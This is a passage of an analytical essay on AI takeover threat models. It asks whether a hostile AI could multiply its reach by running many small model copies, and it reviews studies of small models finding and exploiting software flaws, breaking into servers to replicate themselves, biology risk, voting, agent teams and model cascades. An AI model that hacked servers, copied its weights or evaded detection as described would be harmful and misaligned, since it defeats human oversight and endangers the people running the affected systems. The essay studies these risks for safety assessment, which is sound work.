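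The two institutes also tested Kimi K3, an even larger model. Their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did significantly worse than the newest frontier models, especially at developing exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. However, TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed a simulated attack on a network.

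The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi's weakness. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If Moonshot did so, Kimi may have learned less about exploits because Anthropic's models often refuse to write them, which leaves few examples to copy. A hostile AI training smaller versions of itself wouldn't have to refuse, so those versions might not have the same weakness.

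### The argument over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would give only to selected organisations. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company described a few in detail, including a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security.

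Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, replied that much smaller models could do a large part of this work. Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it has its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. The test gave each of eight models the flawed code, with some explanation of what the code did, and asked for an assessment. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including gpt-oss-20b.

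After a reader pointed out a weakness in the test, AISLE tested the models on the FreeBSD code three times with the flaw and three times with it repaired. The table gives the results for five of the models and Fort's grades for their analysis of the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

| Model | Total parameters | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
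| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |

Fort concludes that hacking ability is "jagged", meaning it doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size or price. In another of AISLE's tests, more than 25 models judged a short program that looks unsafe but isn't. Gpt-oss-20b got it right, while most models from Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong. But that test used a single exercise, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed it.

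The main objection is that AISLE showed the models where to look. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that the models also received hints about what to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum post about the test, compared the test to telling a needle from "a single straw" instead of finding it in a haystack. The commenter also pointed out that the models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code.

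False alarms matter a lot when flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, and one of them has a flaw that an attacker could use. A model that wrongly flags two-thirds of the safe functions would produce about 6,700 false alarms along with the real one. The error rate would probably be lower on ordinary functions, because they resemble flawed code less closely than repaired code does. An attacker could test each suspected flaw automatically, but this would use some of the computing that the smaller model saved.

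Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on how well the models would do alone, and argues that other software should narrow the search and check the answers. Replying to a reader of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort distinguished these "toy experiments with tiny models" from AISLE's real record, which includes more than 180 confirmed flaws. But AISLE found those flaws using a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show what small models can do.

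Small models may also be worse at building attacks. When Fort's team described an obstacle that Mythos had overcome in its FreeBSD exploit, none of the other models thought of the same solution. Several proposed alternatives that looked plausible, but nobody tried them. Fort suspects the strongest models are still ahead at this step, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that a second report also left this possibility open.

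### Building exploits for known flaws

A later benchmark, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), did check whether the attacks worked. It gave ten models 430 tasks based on known flaws, each with three stages: explaining the flaw, demonstrating that it is real, and building an exploit. The researchers could check about a third of the stages automatically, usually by running a model's answer against both the flawed and the repaired software.

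The three open-weight models succeeded on 59 to 64% of the risky requests. Five of the seven closed models scored zero because they refused every risky request, nearly always through a filter that their provider had added, so their scores don't measure their ability. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78% of the harmless requests it accepted, compared with 62 to 68% of all harmless requests for the open models. But Opus 5.5 accepted only requests to explain flaws, so these figures cover different mixes of tasks.

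The benchmark compares open models with closed ones and doesn't sort them by size, but it includes one model that is cheap to run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the successor to V4 Flash. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, another Chinese open model, to build exploits for the same 51 flaws. For these flaws, a working demonstration gives an attacker most of what an exploit requires. V4.1 Flash succeeded on 29 and MiMo on 32. When they also received a working demonstration of each flaw, V4.1 Flash succeeded on 43 and MiMo on 44.

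A model that is cheap to run can often turn a known flaw into an attack, especially if someone else has already done part of the work. But each attempt could use up to 5 million tokens, and the models did not have to find the flaw themselves. Neither part of the benchmark shows how well a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters would do.

### Copying themselves to new machines

An AI that can copy itself could increase its numbers without help if it finds machines with enough memory. Early tests of this skill did not include hacking into other machines. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models copied themselves in more than half of their attempts.

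The Fudan team then gave 32 models, with 1.7 to 123 billion parameters, ten attempts each at self-replication (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Eleven of the models succeeded at least once. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded three times, and one with 32 billion succeeded seven times, as often as the best model with 123 billion. None of the models with fewer than 14 billion parameters succeeded. The results are imprecise because each model had only ten attempts, and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%.

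The models had a lot of help. They received a password for requesting the new machine, and the folder they had to copy contained scripts for starting the model. But the researchers made the task harder by leaving some necessary software off the installation list. The test therefore measured whether a model could carry out a long technical procedure and fix problems along the way, as a system administrator does when moving a program to a new server.

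The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) divides self-replication into parts, such as obtaining computing power, stealing a model's weights and staying active on a new machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a frontier model, so this result doesn't show what smaller models can do. RepliBench also doesn't test whether a model can do all the parts in a row.

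Air and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, told each model to break into a server on a test network, copy a model and the software that runs it onto the server, and check that the copy answered questions. The open-weight models copied themselves, while Claude and GPT models, whose weights are secret, copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

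| Model | Total parameters | Took control of the server | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | secret | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | secret | 97% | 81% |

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, made a working copy in 33% of attempts, the same rate as Qwen3.6-27B. But GPT-5.4 had to move the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B, while Qwen3.6-27B only had to move its own smaller file. Failed runs often ended because the transfer took too long or the model ran out of space for its text. A small model therefore has an advantage in self-replication, because it has less to copy and can run on more machines. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour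 to rent, while Qwen3.5-122B needed two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour.

A model's release date seems to matter more than its size. Qwen3.5-35B never made a working copy, while its successor with the same number of parameters did so in 13% of attempts. Claude Opus 4 always broke in but rarely made a working copy, which Opus 4.6 usually did. The difference between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-122B could be partly chance, since each had fewer than 50 attempts that counted. They also used different agent software.

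Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make more copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread through four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, breaking into each new one through a different flaw. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If every copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps, though a real copy could keep trying.

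The test servers were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and a password for the whole machine stored where an intruder could find it. The researchers also gave the model the server's address. They expect the hardest part outside the laboratory to be finding servers with suitable chips and a usable flaw. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks a company would notice an intruder sending 100 gigabytes through its network each time it broke into a new machine.

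Air and colleagues argue that AI companies move files as large as these models all the time, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. This is more convincing for companies that already work with AI models than for others, but the others would have little reason to own suitable chips anyway. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins argues that a model as powerful as Mythos couldn't currently spread this way because it needs too much hardware. If so, a hostile AI of that power would have to send out models weaker than itself to spread between servers.

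### Biology

Developing a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge and laboratory work, so results from hacking tests may not apply to it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes testing 18 models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters on tasks that included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and answering questions about dangerous biology. Shanghai AI Lab couldn't rule out that most of the models had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks.

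This conclusion may not apply to small models. Only seven of the 18 models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the 11 larger ones could have made up "most" on their own. Shanghai AI Lab also tested the models on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, which roughly measures the knowledge involved. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the score rose from 25% with 8 billion parameters, no better than guessing, to 45% with 70 billion and 54% with 405 billion. But Alibaba's newer Qwen3-8B scored 58%, so better training made up for a fiftyfold difference in size.

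Much of the knowledge needed for this work is uncommon, and small models lose uncommon knowledge first. A small copy with access to published information would still have to judge whether a procedure was going wrong, and why. Laboratory work also needs people or robots, and running more copies doesn't supply them.

An AI that could run even one copy of a strong model would gain little from small models when designing a weapon, because the work might take few enough answers that the strong model could produce them all. Small models would matter to an AI without access to large servers, or to people who could download one and had no other expert help.

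### Skills that shrink well and skills that don't

Shanghai AI Lab's general tests give a rough idea of which kinds of ability depend most on size. This table compares three reasoning models from 2025. GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web and using other tools.

| Model | Total parameters | MATH | GPQA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 97% | 58% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 98% | 68% | 26% |
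| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 685 billion | 98% | 70% | 50% |

The models did about equally well on MATH, which was an easy test by then. The gap was larger on science questions, and largest on GAIA, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored about a quarter as much as R1. These are only three models from two developers, and their scores on programming problems didn't rise steadily with size. But the pattern fits the results of tests of dangerous skills. Small models do well when a task is short, or when it follows a familiar procedure and gives quick feedback, such as writing a persuasive message or setting up a copy on an unprotected server. They do worse when they have to search widely, judge which of their own findings are wrong, or recall specialised facts.

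Better training keeps moving skills from the second group to the first. In Palisade's test, a 27-billion-parameter model from 2026 outperformed the frontier models of mid-2025. So a small model may be able to do next year what only a frontier model can do today. This would help an AI most against defences that don't improve, such as old servers that nobody updates.

None of the tests so far varies only model size. A fairer comparison would use one family of open models trained the same way, with perhaps 8, 30, 120 and 1,000 billion parameters. Researchers would first train the models not to refuse, because refusals hid the ability of most of the closed models in *CyberDualEval*. Every model would then attempt the same three kinds of task: finding unknown flaws in a complete program without hints, copying itself through a monitored network, and correcting laboratory procedures with and without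 access to documents.

Each model should get the same number of chip-hours, as in the proposed test of distilled models. If the 30-billion-parameter model completed as many hacking tasks as the largest one, compute would limit an AI population's hacking much less than the size of frontier models suggests. If it completed none, running more copies of it would not help with hacking. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI would be the natural choice to run the biological tests, and they would probably have to keep some results secret.

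## Whether many weak copies can replace a few strong ones

A high copy ratio only helps an AI if its weak copies can achieve more together than each could alone. A large group of identical weak copies can match a strong one when each copy has some chance of success and a program can check the results, or when someone has already divided a long job into small steps. Such groups do badly when the work is hard to check, when its steps depend closely on one another, or when all the copies make the same mistake.

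### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use many copies is to have each one try the whole problem, then keep an answer that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one success. If each has a 0.1% chance, 50 attempts have only a 5% chance of including one, and it takes about 2,300 attempts to reach 90%. More attempts don't help if the chance per attempt is zero.

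Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts could improve the results of existing models. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from software projects, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% at the first attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more problems than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

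The researchers also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, giving each the same total number of arithmetic operations. The 8-billion-parameter version solved more problems than the 70-billion-parameter one on two sets of mathematics questions and one set of formal proofs. On competitive programming, the larger version almost always solved more. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each, possibly because its training had included too little code.

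The formula predicts that failures should disappear quickly as attempts increase, but the share of problems solved rose slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the formula held for each problem separately, and that the average rose slowly because a few problems had a tiny *p*. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half of its problems and a 0.1% chance on the other half. Ten attempts per problem solve 45% of them, a hundred solve 55%, and a thousand solve 82%. The first few copies bring most of the gain, and after that each improvement takes many times more copies.

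Repeated attempts add little on problems beyond a model's reach. According to *CurveShift* (2026), older models solved 3.8% of hard test items per attempt and only 7.0% within ten attempts. If every item had the same 3.8% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved about 32%. Newer models solved 27.6% in a single attempt. The comparison stops at ten attempts, so a much larger group of the older models might have done somewhat better.

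Repeated attempts can help small models greatly on more ordinary work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested models with 9 billion parameters on tasks that an agent does by typing commands, such as repairing software or setting up a server. With 32 attempts, the best small model solved 84.0% of an easier set of tasks, compared with 72.8% for one attempt by GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models. On a harder set, the two were about level, at 61.8% and 62.3%. But GLM-5.2 also improved with repetition, reaching 92.0% on the easier set. The small model Qwen3.5-9B failed one of the harder tasks all 32 times, while GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts.

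### Finding the attempt that worked

These scores count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so they show what is possible with a perfect checker. Suvarna and colleagues also tested models as checkers. For each task, each model read 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and picked the one it judged most likely to be right. The table shows how often the chosen attempt had succeeded.

| Who chose | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
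|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B (the best small model) | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect checker | 85.0% | 56.2% |

The small models lost more than half of the possible gain because they couldn't tell which attempts had worked. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

Adding copies doesn't solve the problem of picking out the correct answer. In the 2024 experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama produced at least one correct answer to 98.4% of a set of mathematics problems within 10,000 attempts. But the best of the usual ways to pick an answer, such as taking the most common one, got only 41.4% of the problems right, up from 40.5% with a hundred attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that extra attempts keep helping when a reliable checker exists. Without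 one, the accuracy of choosing the most common answer soon stops improving and can fall. If the answer the model is most likely to give is wrong, a larger sample only makes that answer more certain to be chosen.

An AI could check some of the work in a takeover before relying on it. For example, it can run an exploit against its own copy of the target software and see whether it gets in, so thousands of failures would use up only compute. Against a real company, each failed attack might alert the staff. An AI also couldn't test a plan for winning over a government, or its choice of when to act openly, before committing to it.

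### Voting on every step

A copy that gets each step right 90% of the time has practically no chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, even with a million attempts. But if the steps are small enough for copies to compare their answers, they can correct errors as they go.

One method is to keep asking fresh copies for the next step until one answer leads by *k* votes. Suppose there are only two possible answers and *k* is 5. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer five ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer five ahead. The first sequence has five more right votes and five fewer wrong ones than its mirror image, so it is (*p* / (1 − *p*))^5 times as likely. The chance of settling on the wrong answer is therefore

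1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*)

With a *p* of 90% and a lead of five votes, the chance of choosing the wrong answer at a step is about 0.002%. The 1,000-step job then succeeds about 98% of the time, and each step takes about six votes on average. A million-step job would need a lead of only eight, or about ten votes a step, for the same chance of success.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that try to write out the whole solution alone fail beyond five or six disks.

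The researchers' system, MAKER, used fresh copies of gpt-4.1-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to choose each move. Each copy was given only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. MAKER accepted the first answer to lead by three votes. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused copies. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

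An ordinary computer program can easily solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, so the result is mainly about reliability. It also suggests a way around the limit of chip memory. A copy that reads one short prompt needs far less memory for context than an agent with 88,000 tokens of history, so a chip could run many more such copies.

The method depends on three conditions:

- **Someone already has a plan.** The strategy was part of every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues separate carrying out a plan from having the idea for it, and tested only the first.
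- **The steps are small, and the right answer is the most common one.** At 60% accuracy per step, the same reliability takes a lead of 27 and about 135 votes a step. Below 50%, if all the errors go to one wrong answer, voting makes things worse.
- **The copies make their mistakes independently.**

The second condition largely decides whether weak copies save compute. Suppose a strong copy gets 99.9% of steps right and uses 30 times as much compute per step as a weak one. If strong copies accept an answer once it is two votes ahead, they would almost always finish the 1,000 steps. They would use about two votes a step, which takes as much compute as 60 weak votes. Weak copies with 90% accuracy would need about six votes a step to almost always finish, or a tenth of the compute. Weak copies with 60% accuracy would need more than twice as much compute as the strong ones.

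*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) examines a similar choice, between making one agent stronger and running more agents on the same budget. When each copy is barely better than chance, a simple majority vote adds little accuracy. If about 100 independent copies are each right 51% of the time, their majority is right only 58% of the time. Voting would be the worse choice if a single copy using all of that compute could be right more often than that.

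### Thinking longer instead of training more

A weak copy can also use extra compute to think for longer. The researchers Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could match a model's performance with about a tenth of its training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. The 27-fold figure from Ord's rule is within this range.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the estimate against newer models. To score 70% on the science questions in GPQA, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla reports the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but both figures support the original estimate.

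This trade suits a developer who hasn't trained the larger model yet. A hostile AI that already had a strong model's weights would save nothing on training and would use more compute on every task. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters, so generating 14 times as many tokens would take between four and five times as much arithmetic. The AI would have reason to run the weaker copies mainly on machines that couldn't hold the strong model. The extra compute might be smaller if the weaker models were made by distillation, since distilled models can perform better than their own training compute suggests.

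Extra tokens can also make up for less training compute only to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, and that models trained with more compute scored higher at any number of tokens. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on a customer-service test the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity.

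Better training raises the performance a model can reach with more inference compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the two oldest models tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as the inference budget grew. Later models generally kept improving up to the largest budget.

Epoch AI has turned the trade into a formula for total output:

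output ∝ *I* × *T*^*c*

Here *I* is inference compute, *T* is training compute, and *c* is about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Epoch AI expects this tradeoff to hold over only a few orders of magnitude. The formula also assumes that doubling the number of copies doubles the output, which isn't true if the copies repeat one another's mistakes or spend much of their time coordinating.

### Mistakes that every copy makes

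Identical copies can share improvements easily, as devrandom pointed out, but they also share weaknesses. Suppose a model's most likely answer is wrong on one step in a thousand. A 1,000-step job will contain at least one of these steps about 63% of the time, and having more copies vote won't correct the error.

MAKER came close to this problem. Before the researchers discarded the suspicious replies, two copies got the same step wrong far more often than they would if their errors were independent. One step took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt for each copy so that no single phrase misleads all of them. Using several different models might also help, but an AI would first have to obtain them.

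Identical copies also run out of new ideas. *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (2026) describes a search for the chemical formulas of stable crystals. After 3,300 to 4,500 suggestions, GPT-5.4-mini had produced more repeats than new stable formulas. The full-sized GPT-5.4 found far more new stable ones.

### The cost of working together

Most large projects require copies to talk to each other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, compared single agents with teams given the same computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. Most teams had three or four members.

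Teams did best at financial analysis. A single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63.1%, because the team's members could study news, company filings and business operations in parallel. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Each action depended on the one before, and the teams used up their budget on messages about work that one agent could do in a few moves. Teams were also 2 to 15% worse at fixing software. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did no better than single agents. They tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

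The number of turns, or rounds of reasoning, that a team of *n* agents needed grew roughly as

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

This formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, while a single agent took 7.2. Kim and colleagues tested no more than nine agents, so their results may not apply to groups of thousands that are organised differently. A study of web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight and more in larger groups.

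Giving identical copies different jobs doesn't necessarily make them better. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested a team with a planner, a worker and a critic, all running the same 7-billion-parameter model. On simulated household tasks the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and a single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be chance, although the team called the model 1.8 times as often. The planner and critic mostly didn't change what the worker did.

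More copies also can't speed up a job whose steps must happen in order. MAKER can collect the votes for one move in parallel, but it has to choose that move before starting the next. At five seconds a step, a million steps would take 58 days, however many copies were available.

Very large groups of agents can still achieve a lot. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but they ran a strong model.

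### Small teams against a frontier model

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to directly comparing many weak copies with a few strong ones. They gave 12 tasks to agents running Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The tasks included speeding up code for graphics chips, writing formal mathematical proofs and building a browser exploit. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could check its score at any time.

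Agents working separately soon stopped gaining from numbers. The best of 50 agents had already made 81 to 100% of the improvement that 100 agents made. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If the agents' scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score among *N* agents is

μ + σ × *a*_*N*, where *a*_*N* ≈ √(2 ln *N*) for large *N*

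The exact value of *a*_*N* is about 1.5 for 10 agents, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the last. If a strong model's average score were more than four standard deviations above a weak model's, even the best of 10,000 weak agents would usually score below the strong model's average.

Small teams did better than separate agents because they raised the average score. The researchers divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum. The best team beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a formal mathematics task, the best separate agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. Its members copied one another and settled on one solution too early.

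Adding a manager to hand out the work also lowered the scores of Wang and colleagues' agents, whereas a coordinator had helped Kim and colleagues' agents do financial analysis. This is probably because financial analysis splits naturally into parts, while Wang and colleagues' agents were all trying to improve the same solution.

The researchers then compared the small teams with GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, at equal dollar cost. The teams beat five GPT-5.6-sol agents on four of eight tasks. On the formal mathematics task, eight teams scored 52.0 and the five frontier agents scored 47.9, although a single frontier agent beat a single team. GPT-5.6-sol's scores varied little between attempts, so running it more often added little.

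This result may overstate how well the small model compares with the strong one. The researchers priced Qwen3.8-27B by the cost of renting its chips and GPT-5.6-sol by OpenAI's token prices, which probably include a profit, so the strong model would probably do better at equal chip-hours. The GPT-5.6-sol agents also worked alone, without the teamwork that had helped Qwen.

Every task also had an automatic scorer, and small models gain much less from repetition without one. Open-ended work rarely has a scorer. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) concludes that small agents alone are unlikely to be enough for many valuable long tasks, and recommends choosing the model size for each task.

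### A test without a scorer

A better experiment would give two groups of agents the same hardware, such as a rack of 72 chips for a week. One group would run a strong open model such as Kimi K3 and the other a model with about 27 billion parameters. Both groups would work on projects that take skilled people several weeks, such as answering an original research question or finding unknown flaws in a large program. Each group would organise itself in whatever way had worked best in practice runs.

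Each group would choose one result to submit, and experts would judge it without knowing which group had produced it. The experts would also grade a sample of the results the groups rejected, to show whether a group that did badly had produced no good work or had failed to recognise it.

The researchers should repeat the experiment with ten times as many chips. If the small model matched the strong one at equal chip-hours, weak copies could replace strong ones at roughly the copy ratio. If it did worse and hardly improved with ten times the hardware, an AI would still be limited on this kind of work by the number of strong copies it could run.

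## Strong and weak models working together

An AI that had both strong and weak models could combine them instead of running only one kind. Developers already do this, using the strong model only for work the weak one can't do. A router predicts which model a task needs before either starts. A cascade tries the weak model first and passes doubtful answers to the strong one. In delegation, a strong model plans the job, hands parts of it to weak models and checks the results. The compute saved depends mostly on how much work still reaches the strong model and on whether the system detects the weak copies' mistakes.

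### Routers

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained routers to choose between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, which cost about a hundredth as much per token. Their main training data was 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. From these votes a router learns to estimate the probability that the strong model's answer would win. The operator then sets a threshold α, and the rule is:

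use the strong model if P(strong model wins | question) ≥ α, and the weak model otherwise

A higher α sends fewer questions to the strong model. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, the best router had to send 13% of the questions to GPT-4 to close half the gap between Mixtral's score and GPT-4's. A random router had to send 49%. Ong and colleagues report the ratio of these shares as a 3.66-fold saving. Mixtral was already close to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 9.3 and the halfway score was 8.8, so Mixtral alone must have scored about 8.3.

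Closing 80% of the gap between the weak and strong models' scores required sending the strong model 31% of the questions on MT Bench, but 63% on school arithmetic and 70% on a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Routers trained only on the Chatbot Arena votes did little better than chance on those two tests, because the questions were unlike the ones people had voted on. Adding about 1,500 academic questions with known answers to the training data helped noticeably. The routers also worked for pairs of models that were not in their training data, such as the 70- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

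Requests from an agent look even less like chat questions, so Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), mostly at Microsoft, built Switchcraft, a router for agents that use tools. It picks the cheapest model that it predicts will make the right tool call.

OpenAI launched what was probably the most widely used router with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model by the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals such as users switching models. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said soon after launch that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of paying Plus users from 7% to 24% (Willison 2025).

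Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically routing free users and those on its cheapest subscription to the reasoning model. The Decoder suggests that most users didn't want to wait for slow answers. Waiting would matter less to an AI population, which might care more that routers have to judge how hard a task is before anyone has tried it.

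### Cascades

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built cascades from the commercial models of the time. One of them read financial headlines and predicted which way the price of gold would move:

1. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered first.
2. A much smaller scoring model rated the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade stopped.
3. Otherwise J1-L, with 7.5 billion parameters, answered, and the cascade accepted any answer that scored above 0.37.
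4. If that failed too, GPT-4 answered.

This version cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 and was slightly more accurate, because the cheap models sometimes correctly answered questions that GPT-4 got wrong. When Chen and colleagues only required cascades to match the accuracy of the best single model, the cascades cut costs by 98.3% on the headlines, 73.3% on a legal task and 59.2% on reading comprehension. The savings required labelled examples that resembled the real questions.

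If the weak model costs *c*_w per task, the strong one costs *c*_s, and the cascade escalates a share *e* of tasks, the expected cost of a task is

*c*_w + *e* × *c*_s

Suppose the weak model uses 1 unit of compute per task, the strong model uses 20, and 20% of tasks are escalated. The average task then takes 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units, compared with 20 for the strong model alone. A perfect router would use 4.8 units, because it would send the hard tasks straight to the strong model. The small difference suggests that when the weak model uses much less compute than the strong one, an AI might as well let it try every task first.

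The formula also puts a ceiling on the saving. Suppose a share *f* of the work has to go to the strong model. The gain over using the strong model for everything is

*c*_s / (*c*_w + *f* × *c*_s) = 1 / (*c*_w/*c*_s + *f*)

As the weak model uses less compute, *c*_w/*c*_s shrinks towards zero, and the gain approaches 1/*f* but can't exceed it. The table shows how soon this limit matters.

| Share that needs the strong model | Gain if the weak model is 20 times cheaper | Gain if it is 100 times cheaper | Ceiling |
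|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 17 | 50 | 100 |

If half the work needs the strong model, a weak model that used no compute would only double the output. That share has to be measured in compute rather than number of tasks, because hard tasks are often long. If 20% of tasks need the strong model, and each takes it four times as much compute as an easy task would, those tasks make up half the work. Output can then at most double, compared with the fivefold limit you would get by counting tasks.

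### When the checker is wrong

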